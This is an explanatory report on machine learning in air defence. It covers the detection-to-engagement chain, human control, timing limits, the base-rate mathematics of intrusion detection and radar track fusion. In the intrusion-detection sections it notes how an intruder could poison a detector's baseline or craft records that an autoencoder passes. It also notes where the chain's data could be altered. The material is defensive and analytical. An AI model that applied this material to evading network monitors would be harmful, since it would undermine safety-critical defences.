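# Machine learning in national air defence: cyber-defence, sensor data and human control

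## How a national air defence works and where machine learning enters

A national air defence is the set of radars, computers, people and weapons with which a state watches its airspace, identifies what is flying there and, if necessary, stops it. Almost everything on its screens is harmless, such as airliners, private aeroplanes, police helicopters and sometimes flocks of birds. Military writers use the term "command and control" for the people, software and networks through which a defence assesses threats and directs its weapons. Software has done part of this work for decades. Armed forces are now adding machine learning, which means programs that learn their behaviour from examples in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The most important uses for this report are watching the defence's own networks for intruders and interpreting sensor data.

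### From radar echo to interception

Suppose an aircraft approaches Britain from the north, has filed no flight plan and does not answer the radio. *Watch the skies*, a public walk-through by the Royal Air Force (RAF), describes a similar case from first detection to the aircraft's departure.

The first step is detection, in which military and civilian radars on the ground send out radio pulses and time the echoes. The RAF's *Respond to threats* adds mobile units, aircraft and satellites to these sensors. An older trade article, Halldale's *National Aerospace Surveillance and Control*, adds data from civil air traffic control and from neighbours such as Norway, Denmark and Iceland.

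A radar echo may come from an aircraft, but also from rain, waves or a bird. Under *JP 3-01*, the American joint doctrine on air and missile threats, a machine process or a human operator has to evaluate detections before they become a track. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. In outline, the software predicts where the object should be at the radar's next sweep, looks for an echo near that spot and corrects the estimate. Each track carries a common label, so that people at different sites know they are discussing the same object.

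Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one set of tracks, so that an aircraft detected by three radars appears only once. In Britain this happens at the control and reporting centre at RAF Boulmer, where, according to Forces News, a system named Guardian turns radar and radio data into a real-time map. Staff there identify the tracks and share the result, called the recognised air picture, with the national operations centre at High Wycombe.

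Operators use several kinds of evidence to identify an aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but a missing answer is weak evidence of an enemy, since a transponder can break and a civilian aircraft has no military codes. Even friendly forces need to take care with the exchange. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) resulted from an order to strengthen the procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF of the time. Operators also compare the aircraft's track with flight plans and approved routes, and watch how it behaves. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) sets out three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of craft it is, and its intent.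 The Air Force judges electronic methods to be the fastest and most reliable, but they help far more with the first two levels than with intent.

*JP 3-01* lets a commander accept weaker identification when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, although this raises the risk of shooting down friendly forces by mistake (fratricide). The American forces reissued *JP 3-01* in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only a one-word change to its definition of combat identification.

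Next, someone has to decide whether the track is a threat and what to send against it. In the RAF's example, the operations centre at High Wycombe decides to launch fighters, and Boulmer passes the order to pilots at Lossiemouth. A second crew waits in its cockpits at Coningsby, a tanker aircraft stands by, and controllers at Swanwick clear a direct route through civil traffic. The fighters meet the intruder and escort it away without an engagement, which is the use of a weapon against a track.

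American doctrine separates the authority to prepare to engage a track from the authority to fire on it. Commit authority permits a unit to prepare, such as by pointing a missile battery's radar at the track, while engagement authority permits it to fire. The two decisions stay separate even when one unit holds both powers. To avoid escalation, a commander can delegate commit authority while keeping engagement authority at a higher headquarters.

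### The networks that carry the chain

Every step depends on data that some computer or link has to deliver intact.

| Step | What carries it | What an intruder could alter or block |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar processors and the lines from remote sites | Delay or cut the feed, add or remove echoes |
| Tracks and air picture | Fusion computers, data links between sites | Shift a position, duplicate or drop a track |
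| Identification | IFF equipment, flight-plan feeds, stored codes and routes | Change a label, or the reference data behind it |
| Threat evaluation and choice of weapon | Command-post computers, stored zones and priorities | Change a ranking or the edge of a zone |
| Engagement | Voice circuits and data links to pilots and launchers | Hold up an order or an update on the target |

These effects follow from what each step needs, not from records of attacks. Some would also look like ordinary faults. *JP 3-01* notes that participants on the same data links may see different identity information because their equipment implements the messages differently. A disagreement between two screens is therefore weak evidence of an intruder.

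Spreading data over more networks or into the cloud gives attackers more places to attack, according to John Breitenbach of RTI in *Connected combat* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025). RTI sells software for connecting military systems, but the point holds for any network. Uniform software has a similar drawback. The RAF upgraded Boulmer so that it, its back-up site at Swanwick and the national operations centre all run the same version. This makes it easier for one site to take over from another, but a flaw in that version is probably present at all three.

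According to *JP 3-01*, signs of a cyber attack on air defence systems may be a warning that aircraft or missiles are on their way. The people guarding the network and the people watching the radar picture therefore have reason to talk to each other.

### Fixed rules and learned models

A fixed rule might label a track friendly if it answers IFF correctly and keeps to its assigned route. An engineer can inspect that rule and work out what it will do. To build a learned model, engineers show a program thousands of radar returns labelled "bird" or "drone", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting model contains no written rule to inspect, and often nobody can state in words the rule it follows.

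Both kinds of software can run without a person, so "automatic" does not distinguish them, and neither does "artificial intelligence". Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote the director of the US Missile Defense Agency saying in 2019 that artificial intelligence was already present in weapons 15 or 20 years earlier. They also cite a report that new algorithms helped the Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made naval gun, find targets faster. They count this as a sign of artificial intelligence, but the new algorithms may have been learned or may simply have been better fixed rules.

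The published descriptions show that the middle of the chain is built on fixed rules. The identification matrix in *JP 3-01* works as a logic tree, sorting each track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. In the systems Bode and Watts describe, the computer compares a target's path and speed with approved engagement zones, and parameters set in advance determine which target has priority. They listed machine learning under "potential future systems".

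That was the situation in 2021. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for NATO commanders, describes artificial intelligence as already part of military practice, mostly as narrow tools for jobs such as image recognition, anomaly detection, translation and maintenance forecasting. It advises commanders to treat AI as decision support. Of these jobs, image recognition and anomaly detection are the ones relevant to air defence, and they take place before the logic tree or alongside it.

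Alongside the chain, intrusion detection monitors network traffic or computers for signs of an attacker. Fixed-rule systems look for the marks of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when data differ from that, so it may catch an attack nobody has described. Radar feeds seem well suited to this method because their messages are regular. But a crisis or a large exercise also makes traffic abnormal, and false alarms do the most harm at those times.

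The chain starts with reading sensor data. Breitenbach gives the example of a program that uses radar, video and a library of known threats to decide whether an object is a bird, a drone or a missile. The answer then goes to the identification step, where a fixed rule may treat it as fact.

In *AI-Enabled War-in-the-Air*, Layton imagines a much larger role for machine learning. Hundreds of cheap sensors would process their own data and send the results to a fusion centre, where programs would draw the air picture, predict the enemy's next moves and give a commander a ranked list of targets with a weapon for each. After approval, software would assign the weapons. This is an untested concept for future forces, and Layton thinks such programs are very good at finding things but fairly easy to fool.

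Either kind of learned program can be judged by its detection rate, the share of hostile cases that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that do. A third measure is precision, the share of alarms that are true. Suppose a program processes 100 hostile drones and 1,000 birds, and raises an alarm for 90 of the drones and 50 of the birds. Its detection rate is 90 per cent, its false alarm rate is 5 per cent, and its precision is 90 out of 140, or about 64 per cent. An operator who has just heard an alarm cares about precision, which falls as the base rate, the share of all cases that are hostile, gets smaller.

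All these figures were measured on particular data and may not hold on other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can come from a new type of drone, winter weather after a summer of training, or a software upgrade that changes the network's normal traffic. Chochtoulas and colleagues warn that models can fail unpredictably outside their training data. Fixed rules also fail in unforeseen conditions, but an engineer can read the rule and see why.

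### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system acts only after a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

Bode and Watts use a finer scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking it;
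- a person picks from a list that a program suggests;
- a program picks the target and a person must approve;
- a program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto;
- a program picks the target and attacks with no person involved.

They class the third arrangement as "on the loop", although the more common term for it is "in the loop". They argue that a person with a few seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen is in much the same position as one with a few seconds to object. But if the person does nothing, the weapon stays on its launcher under an approval rule and fires under a veto rule.

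The same system can move between these arrangements. Many air defence weapons have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system detects and fires within preset limits. A single engagement can also combine arrangements. An officer who approves a launch is in the loop for that decision, but software may have formed the track, fused it and labelled it hostile without anyone checking.

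### How many seconds there are

How much any of this approval is worth depends on time, and for low-flying targets the curve of the Earth sets the limit. From a height *h* the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, which engineers allow for by using a radius one third larger than the real one. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, a radar at height *h*₁ can then see a target at height *h*₂ from about

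4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

A radar 20 metres above the ground can detect a missile flying at 50 metres from about 47.6 kilometres away (4.12 × (√20 + √50)). At 250 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in about 190 seconds.

The defence cannot use all 190 seconds for human judgement. In an illustration with round numbers, which don't describe any real system, tracking takes 15 seconds, identification takes 30, and assigning a weapon and readying the launcher takes another 10. The interceptor averages 700 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 10 kilometres from the target. The radar stands beside the target and detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. The missile reaches the 10-kilometre mark after 150 seconds, and the interceptor needs 14 seconds to get there, so it must launch by second 136. The routine steps take 55 of those 136 seconds, which leaves 81 for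 human judgement.

| Target | First visible | Arrives after | Latest launch | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 10,000 m, 250 m/s | 430 km | 1,722 s | 1,667 s | 1,612 s |
| Drone at 50 m, 50 m/s | 47.6 km | 951 s | 737 s | 682 s |
| Missile at 50 m, 250 m/s | 47.6 km | 190 s | 136 s | 81 s |
| Missile at 50 m, 700 m/s | 47.6 km | 68 s | 39 s | none: 16 s short |

The high aircraft gives defenders almost half an hour to respond, which is enough time for a chain of headquarters, telephone calls and fighter pilots to work. For the slower missile, 81 seconds is an optimistic figure. A commander who wants time for a second shot might plan the first hit at 20 kilometres instead of 10, which cuts the available time to 27 seconds.

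The defence would probably have less than 682 seconds to respond to the drone. According to *JP 3-01*, traditional early-warning systems have difficulty detecting and tracking small, slow, low-flying drones. If the radar first detects the drone at 5 kilometres, the drone arrives in 100 seconds, leaving less time to respond than the missile does. A learned classifier that recognised the drone earlier would add time, provided that handling its false alarms did not take up the time gained.

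The routine steps alone take too long against the fastest missile, so some of them have to be faster. Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 air defence systems gives reported times from detection to engagement in automatic mode of about six seconds for several short-range weapons and nine to ten for the Russian S-400. These figures come from open sources, including makers' publicity, and outsiders cannot check them. Bode and Watts ask whether a person can deliberate in six seconds, which is the right question for automatic mode, where the weapon fires as soon as it is ready. In manual mode, the same speed gives the operator more time to decide. Cutting the 55 seconds in the example to 10 would leave 29 seconds for a decision against the fastest missile, instead of none.

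Raising the radar adds far more warning time than speeding up the software. A radar on an aircraft circling 9,000 metres above the defended site has a horizon of about 420 kilometres for the same low missile, which would take 28 minutes to cover that distance at 250 metres a second. Real radars will not pick up a small missile that far away, but detecting it at even a quarter of the distance would more than double the warning. The extra warning depends on the aircraft's data link, and if an intruder or jammer cuts it, the defence is back to 190 seconds.

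## The mathematics of detecting rare intrusions

An intruder who alters a radar's reports or copies files from a command post usually leaves traces in network traffic or computer logs. An intrusion detector has to find those traces among perhaps millions of harmless records a day. Because hostile records are so rare, a detector that almost never flags a harmless record can still produce mostly false alarms.

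### Three ways to look for an intruder

Signature detection is the fixed-rule method described earlier. A signature might be a particular sequence of bytes, and somebody has to know the attack before they can write a signature for it. A looser signature catches more variants of an attack. It also matches more harmless traffic, as Stefan Axelsson points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

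A classifier learns to tell attacks from normal traffic by training on examples of both. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure: an expert collects and labels recordings, a powerful computer trains the model, and a monitoring device on the network runs a copy. A classifier may recognise variants that no signature covers exactly. But labelling is slow and expensive, attacks change, and traffic that is normal on one network may be odd on another.

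An anomaly detector can be trained on examples of normal traffic alone. It may catch new attacks, as well as legitimate users who abuse their access. It cannot distinguish hostile activity from activity that is merely unusual, and Axelsson warns that an intruder may train it to classify his activity as normal.

### An autoencoder on a radar's data stream

Many anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input. The middle of the network holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network has to use regularities in the data, such as two values that always rise together, instead of copying every value.

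In *RadArnomaly*, Cohen, Levy and colleagues (2021) placed an anomaly detector on the link between a radar and the systems that use its data, such as a missile system. They assumed that an intruder had got inside the radar's controller or network and was changing messages without the operators noticing. Two of the researchers worked for the radar maker IAI ELTA.

The first step is to choose features, the values the program will examine. Each message describes one detection, called a plot, and identifies the track it belongs to. Cohen and colleagues used ten categories, including the type of object and whether the system classifies it as hostile, and 17 numbers about how the object's positions relate to each other. The software converts the categories to numbers, and the network receives 27 inputs. Its layers narrow to ten numbers and widen again to 27.

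They then trained the network on normal tracks only, keeping back a fifth of the tracks to check it.

In use, the program measures how badly the network reproduces each new plot. For *n* numerical features with inputs *x* and outputs *y*, a common measure of this reconstruction error is

√(Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² / *n*).

Suppose there are only three features, each scaled between 0 and 1. A normal plot has the values (0.60, 0.40, 0.20) and the network returns (0.58, 0.41, 0.22), an error of about 0.02. An intruder changes the third value to 0.80. The network has learned that a low third value goes with the other two, so it returns (0.62, 0.45, 0.35), and the error rises to about 0.26. Cohen and colleagues use a similar error for numerical features and add a penalty for each category to which the network gave a low probability.

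In the last step, the detector averages the errors of all plots in a track and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, which is the highest average among the held-back normal tracks. This rule is simple but fragile, since one odd track in the held-back data can raise the threshold for every later track. Mirsky and colleagues, whose detector also sets its threshold from normal traffic, warn that an intruder already on the network during training may escape detection.

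A high error is good evidence that a record differs from the training data, but a low error is weaker evidence that the record resembles them. If the normal data are pairs of equal numbers between 1 and 10, an autoencoder can store the shared value in its middle layer and reproduce both numbers from it. It may then also reproduce (1000, 1000) perfectly, although no training example is close to it. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders reproduce some anomalies perfectly, however far those are from the training data. They found the same failure in experiments with more complex networks. An intruder who knows the model could try to produce records of this kind.

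### Why most alarms are false

Let *π* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. An alarm can arise in two ways. The event is hostile and the detector catches it, which has probability *πd*, or the event is harmless and the detector is wrong, which has probability (1 − *π*)*f*. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of both:

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

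If a network has one million events a day, ten of them hostile, a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% will catch 9.9 hostile events on an average day. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, which is 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless events. Its precision is therefore 9.9 out of about 1,010 alarms, or about 1%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision, detection rate 99% | Precision, detection rate 70% |
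|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 7% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 1 | 91% | 88% |

Missing three in ten intrusions instead of one in a hundred barely changes the precision, while each tenfold cut in the false alarm rate raises it a great deal. Precision reaches 50% only when the false alarm rate falls to about the base rate, which is 1 in 100,000 here.

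The alarm in the example is still informative. Before the alarm, the odds that an event is hostile are 1 to 99,999. The alarm multiplies these odds by *d*/*f*, which is 990, raising them to about 1 to 101. An analyst has good reason to look at that event before others, but would be wrong to assume it is an attack.

Axelsson reached much the same result for a small office with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be true. He assumed that people would tolerate at most 50% of alarms being false, which he considered a generous limit. He drew on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested this in computer security.

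A detector can be useless in practice even if researchers regard its false alarm rate as excellent. Mirsky and colleagues call a rate of 0.1% "very low". *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) reports 340 traffic flows a second on an industrial test network. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that judged every flow on that network would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

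Common summary scores hide this. In the example, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate. Another score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random hostile case higher than a random harmless one, so the base rate has no effect on it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns fraud with faked voices and video, analyses a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of honest calls. When attacks fall from 1% of calls to 0.1%, its precision drops from 47.6% to 8.3%, while the area under the curve stays the same.

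Axelsson expected faster computers to worsen the problem by producing more harmless records without a matching rise in attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still treats the base rate as a main cause of overload, and cites one operations centre where about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

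### The closed-world argument

Bayes' rule takes a detector's detection and false-alarm rates as given. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why learned detectors struggle to achieve good rates on real networks when machine learning does so well elsewhere. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble past examples than things nobody has seen before. A spam filter is trained on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and new spam mostly resembles old spam. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and has to treat anything unlike it as suspect.

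Anomaly detection would work in a closed world, where the training data cover everything normal, but real networks keep producing harmless novelties, such as a new program, a failed router or a change of shift. Sommer and Paxson add that mistakes do more harm here than in most successful uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. The analyst also needs to know what an anomaly means, and the detector shows only that something is unusual. They advised researchers to pick a narrow kind of attack and to understand why a detector works on it, rather than to give up on machine learning for this work.

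Mirsky and colleagues use the closed-world argument against classifiers, since nobody can collect every kind of attack for the training data. Both criticisms are right, because a classifier needs a fairly complete sample of attacks and an anomaly detector needs a fairly complete sample of normal activity. The sample of normal activity is probably easier to get on a network whose owners control what runs on it. Signature systems don't avoid the problem either. In a test for the American defence research agency DARPA that Axelsson discusses, their detection rates fell sharply on attacks new to them.

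*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists the closed-world and base-rate problems as structural weaknesses of conventional detectors, and cites them as a reason to use systems that reason over reference material. Such systems draw on knowledge of attacks from outside the network, which weakens the closed-world objection. The same formula still determines what share of their alarms are real, so that share still depends on how rare intrusions are.

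### Ways to reduce the thousand false alarms

Security teams rarely act on alarms one by one. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is about 1%. The team's software merges alarms about the same machine in the same hour into one incident. If the false alarms come in bursts of ten, each about one machine in one hour, they become 100 incidents. If the ten true alarms come from ten separate intrusions, precision rises to about 9% (10 out of 110). If they all come from one intrusion on one machine in the same hour, they merge into one incident and precision stays near 1% (1 out of 101). Grouping shortens the queue in both cases, but it improves precision only when false alarms bunch together more than true ones.

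A group of alarms can also reveal a pattern that no single alarm contains, such as a failed login followed by a new account and a large transfer. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) links alarms that share properties and occur close together, so that each group matches one step of an attack, and then compares the group with past incidents. The comparison helps most with attacks that resemble old ones, so it is also subject to the closed-world problem. Averaging over a group can hide changes to a few of its members. If an intruder alters 5 of the 50 plots in a track, the track's average error rises by only a tenth of the average rise in those five.

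Ranking puts the most suspicious alarms at the top, so an analyst who can examine 50 a day might find all ten true ones among them, a precision of 20%. But taking the top 50 is the same as setting a stricter threshold that flags 40 harmless events in a million. Ranking helps only if the detector's scores can separate hostile from harmless events that well.

*Evaluating Deception* notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. In air defence, those might be messages that change a track's identity. If 10,000 of the million daily events are of that kind, and five of the ten hostile events are among them, the original detector gives about ten false alarms for five true ones, a precision of 33%. The other five hostile events would go unchecked.

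In theory, using detectors in stages is more powerful. Suppose an event must trigger two detectors to raise an alarm. If each has the rates in the example and their mistakes are independent, the combined false alarm rate is one in a million, the combined detection rate is 98%, and precision is about 91%. But independence is doubtful, because an unusual software update may trigger both. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 500 remain and precision is about 2%. Engineers therefore have to test the second detector on the first one's false alarms, which are the hardest cases for it, rather than on ordinary traffic.

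Combining detectors can produce more false alarms than using one alone. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested programs that spot AI-generated images and found that a combination of detectors had a false alarm rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. At a base rate of 1%, the combination's precision was 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal. Waiting for more evidence is reasonable when an intruder is slowly exploring an office network, but much less attractive when the suspect message is about a missile and the operator has 81 seconds to decide, as in the earlier example.

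There is little field evidence for these remedies. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of filtering, ranking, grouping and AI assistance for analysts, and only a small subset included evidence from working operations centres.

### Whether military traffic is easier to learn

Some military networks are far more regular than an office network. MIL-STD-1553 is a standard for the data link between devices on military aircraft. The devices communicate by command and response and take turns on the line (Stan, Elovici and colleagues, 2017, *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus*), so a message out of turn stands out. Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022), in *AnoMili*, report detection rates above 99.45% with few false alarms on two hardware test rigs.

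This is the best answer to Sommer and Paxson, because such a link comes close to a closed world. It also weakens the case for machine learning, since an engineer could write many of the same checks as fixed rules. An air defence system has other networks too, where maintenance work, software updates and connections to allies make normal traffic much harder to define.

Radar data have a regular format, but their content varies with what is in the sky. On recordings from four real radars with artificial attacks added, Cohen and colleagues' detector caught 88% of manipulations on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.59%. At that rate, a radar with 10,000 normal tracks a day would produce about 159 false alarms daily. If an intruder altered one track a day, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. An intruder who sends plausible values in the right format and at the right time may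 cause no alarm.

### What has to be measured

Bayes' rule determines any model's precision from the base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. These three rates have to be measured on the network in question, because results can change greatly with the data. In *HIDBench* (2026), a test of language models as intrusion detectors, average precision fell from 0.839 to 0.237 between two editions of one dataset.

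The false alarm rate is the easiest to measure, because harmless events are plentiful. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless events, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 events without a false alarm, or about seven hours of data at a million events a day. But false alarms come in bursts, so a limit established over seven quiet hours may not hold during an exercise, a storm or the day after a software upgrade.

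Detection rates are hard to establish. At 95% confidence, a detector that catches ten test attacks out of ten may still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, and showing a rate of at least 99% takes about 300 attacks without a miss. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, because unnoticed intrusions are missing from the count. With a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the precision (the share of alarms that are real intrusions) is 9% if one event in a million is hostile and 91% if 100 in a million are.

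## The mathematics of combining sensor data

The programs that draw the recognised air picture estimate where each object is, what kind of object it is and which radar echoes came from it. Every estimate has some error, and the software needs a measure of that error to combine the estimates. The standard formulas work well when the errors of different sensors are independent, but they overstate the certainty of the result when the errors are correlated.

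### Prediction and correction

Most trackers use some form of the Kalman filter for the cycle of prediction and correction described earlier. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give a version with an extra term for commands to a robot, which a radar tracking somebody else's aircraft can leave out. The prediction step is

*x*′ = *Ax*,  *P*′ = *APA*ᵀ + *Q*,

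and the correction step is

*r* = *z* − *Cx*′,  *S* = *CP*′*C*ᵀ + *R*,  *K* = *P*′*C*ᵀ*S*⁻¹,

*x* = *x*′ + *Kr*,  *P* = (*I* − *KC*)*P*′.

A prime marks a predicted value, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, ⁻¹ means the inverse, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The table explains the other symbols using the example of an aircraft flying straight at a radar that sweeps every four seconds. Errors are given as standard deviations, so about two-thirds of actual errors are smaller than the figure shown.

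| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Current estimate of the object's distance and speed | 40,000 m away, closing at 250 m/s |
| *P* | Covariance: the squared errors of the estimate, and how they vary together | Errors of 60 m and 20 m/s, unrelated |
| *A* | Rule of motion from one sweep to the next | Distance falls by 4 s × speed |
| *Q* | Added uncertainty for manoeuvres | None |
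| *z* | The radar's new measurement | 39,100 m |
| *C* | Selects the part of the estimate that the radar measures | Distance only |
| *R* | Squared error of the measurement | (50 m)² |
| *r* | Innovation: measurement minus prediction | 100 m |
| *S* | Expected squared size of the innovation | 12,500 m² |
| *K* | Gain: how far the innovation moves the estimate | 0.8 for distance |

The filter predicts a distance of 39,000 metres. The estimate's error has grown from 60 to 100 metres, because four seconds at an uncertain speed add 80 metres and √(60² + 80²) is 100. The echo appears 100 metres further out than predicted. Since the prediction's squared error is four times the radar's, the filter moves its estimate 80% of the way towards the echo, to 39,080 metres, and the error falls to about 45 metres. Although the radar measured only distance, the filter also lowers the estimated speed to about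 237 metres a second, because an aircraft further away than expected has probably been flying more slowly.

None of the formulas for *P* contains the measurement *z*. The filter calculates its error from the engineers' assumptions about the aircraft and the radar, so the figure of 45 metres is only as accurate as those assumptions. If *Q* is too small and the aircraft turns, the calculated error keeps shrinking while the real one grows. Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring *r*²/*S*, which should average about 1 over many sweeps when the radar measures one quantity. A higher average means that the filter underestimates its error. In the example, *r*²/*S* is 0.8, which is unremarkable for a single sweep.

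The basic Kalman filter also assumes that motion and measurement follow linear rules and that errors follow a bell curve. Radars measure range and angle, which do not convert linearly into map coordinates. The extended Kalman filter approximates this curved relationship with a straight line at the current estimate, which works well as long as the error is small enough that the relationship is nearly straight over that range.

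### Which echo belongs to which track

The calculation so far assumed a single echo that really came from the aircraft. A radar usually returns many, some of them from other aircraft, birds or rain. Gating discards those too far from the prediction to be plausible. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

*D*² = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*,

which counts distance in units of the expected error. For one measured quantity, 99% of genuine echoes have a *D*² below 6.63, provided the model is right. In the example that allows 288 metres either side of the prediction. A sideways gate of the same size would lose an aircraft that turned at 4 *g* for the whole four seconds, since it would end up about 300 metres off its straight course. A wider gate would keep the aircraft and let in more birds.

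Several echoes may still fall inside the gates of several tracks. There are seven ways to match two tracks with two echoes if either aircraft may have gone undetected and either echo may be false. The counting formula in *Maneuvering, Multi-Target Tracking using Particle Filters* (2019) gives about 235 million ways for ten tracks and ten echoes. Gating removes most of these, and trackers have three common methods for handling the rest.

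Nearest-neighbour association gives each track the closest echo. Suppose tracks A and B are predicted to be at 0 and 200 metres along a line, the echoes are at 110 and 330 metres, and the expected error is 100 metres. If B takes its closest echo, at 110 metres, the only echo left for A is 330 metres away, outside its gate. Global nearest neighbour chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total *D*², so A gets the echo at 110 metres and B gets the echo at 330. *MOTLEE* (2023), a tracking method for teams of robots, finds this set with the Hungarian algorithm, which is exact and remains fast as the number of tracks and echoes grows.

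The Mahalanobis distance favours tracks with large expected errors, because they count as close to almost everything, a flaw that *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) sets out to correct. An echo 100 metres from a track with an expected error of 50 metres has a *D*² of 4, while the same echo, 300 metres from a track with an expected error of 200 metres, has a *D*² of only 2.25. Distance alone would therefore match the echo to the less precise track. But that track's bell curve is lower and wider, and once the calculation includes the height of the curve, the echo is about 1.7 times as likely under the more precise track.

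Joint probabilistic data association corrects each track with the weighted average innovation Σ*βⱼrⱼ* instead of choosing a single echo. The weight *βⱼ* is the probability that echo *j* came from the track's object, calculated by considering all tracks and echoes together. Suppose two aircraft fly close together, with predictions at 0 and 100 metres, echoes at 40 and 80, and an expected error of 100 metres. If each aircraft produced one echo, the natural pairing has a probability of 60% and the swapped pairing 40%. The averaging then pulls one track towards 56 metres and the other towards 64. This is reasonable if the aim is a small average error, but the two tracks may merge into what looks like one aircraft.

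A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both pairings and waits for more data. If the data from the next sweep are ten times as likely under the swapped pairing, that pairing's probability rises from 40% to 87%. The number of hypotheses multiplies at every sweep, so the software has to delete unlikely ones, and it may delete the right one. Waiting for three more sweeps would also use 12 of the 81 seconds left for judgement in the earlier missile example.

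Association errors do more damage in air defence than the resulting position errors suggest, because each track carries an identity label. If two tracks swap echoes as a friendly and a hostile aircraft cross, each aircraft continues under the other's label. Both position estimates may still be excellent, and *r*²/*S* may look normal.

### Two estimates of one position

Suppose two radar sites estimate an aircraft's position along one line, with errors *σ*₁ = 100 metres and *σ*₂ = 50 metres. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, and the fused error *σ* follows from

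1/*σ*² = 1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂².

This gives 1/10,000 + 1/2,500 = 1/2,000, so *σ* is about 45 metres. The weights are 20% for the first site and 80% for the second. The calculation is the same as the Kalman correction above, with a second site in place of the prediction.

If the errors have a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together, the true squared error with the same weights is 2,000 + 1,600*ρ*. At full correlation, the true error is 60 metres, which is larger than the error from the second site alone, but the system still reports 45 metres.

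Covariance intersection is a cautious rule for estimates whose correlation nobody knows. It combines two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, with covariances *P*₁ and *P*₂, by

*P*⁻¹ = *ωP*₁⁻¹ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹,

*x* = *P*(*ωP*₁⁻¹*x*₁ + (1 − *ω*)*P*₂⁻¹*x*₂).

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1, and the software picks the value that minimises the fused error. Because the two weights add up to one, the rule never counts the full information of both estimates. For the two sites, the best *ω* is 0, so the fused error is 50 metres and the less accurate site contributes nothing. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which two estimates each have a squared error of 1. Treating them as independent would reduce the squared error to 0.5, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1, which is correct if one estimate is a copy of the other.

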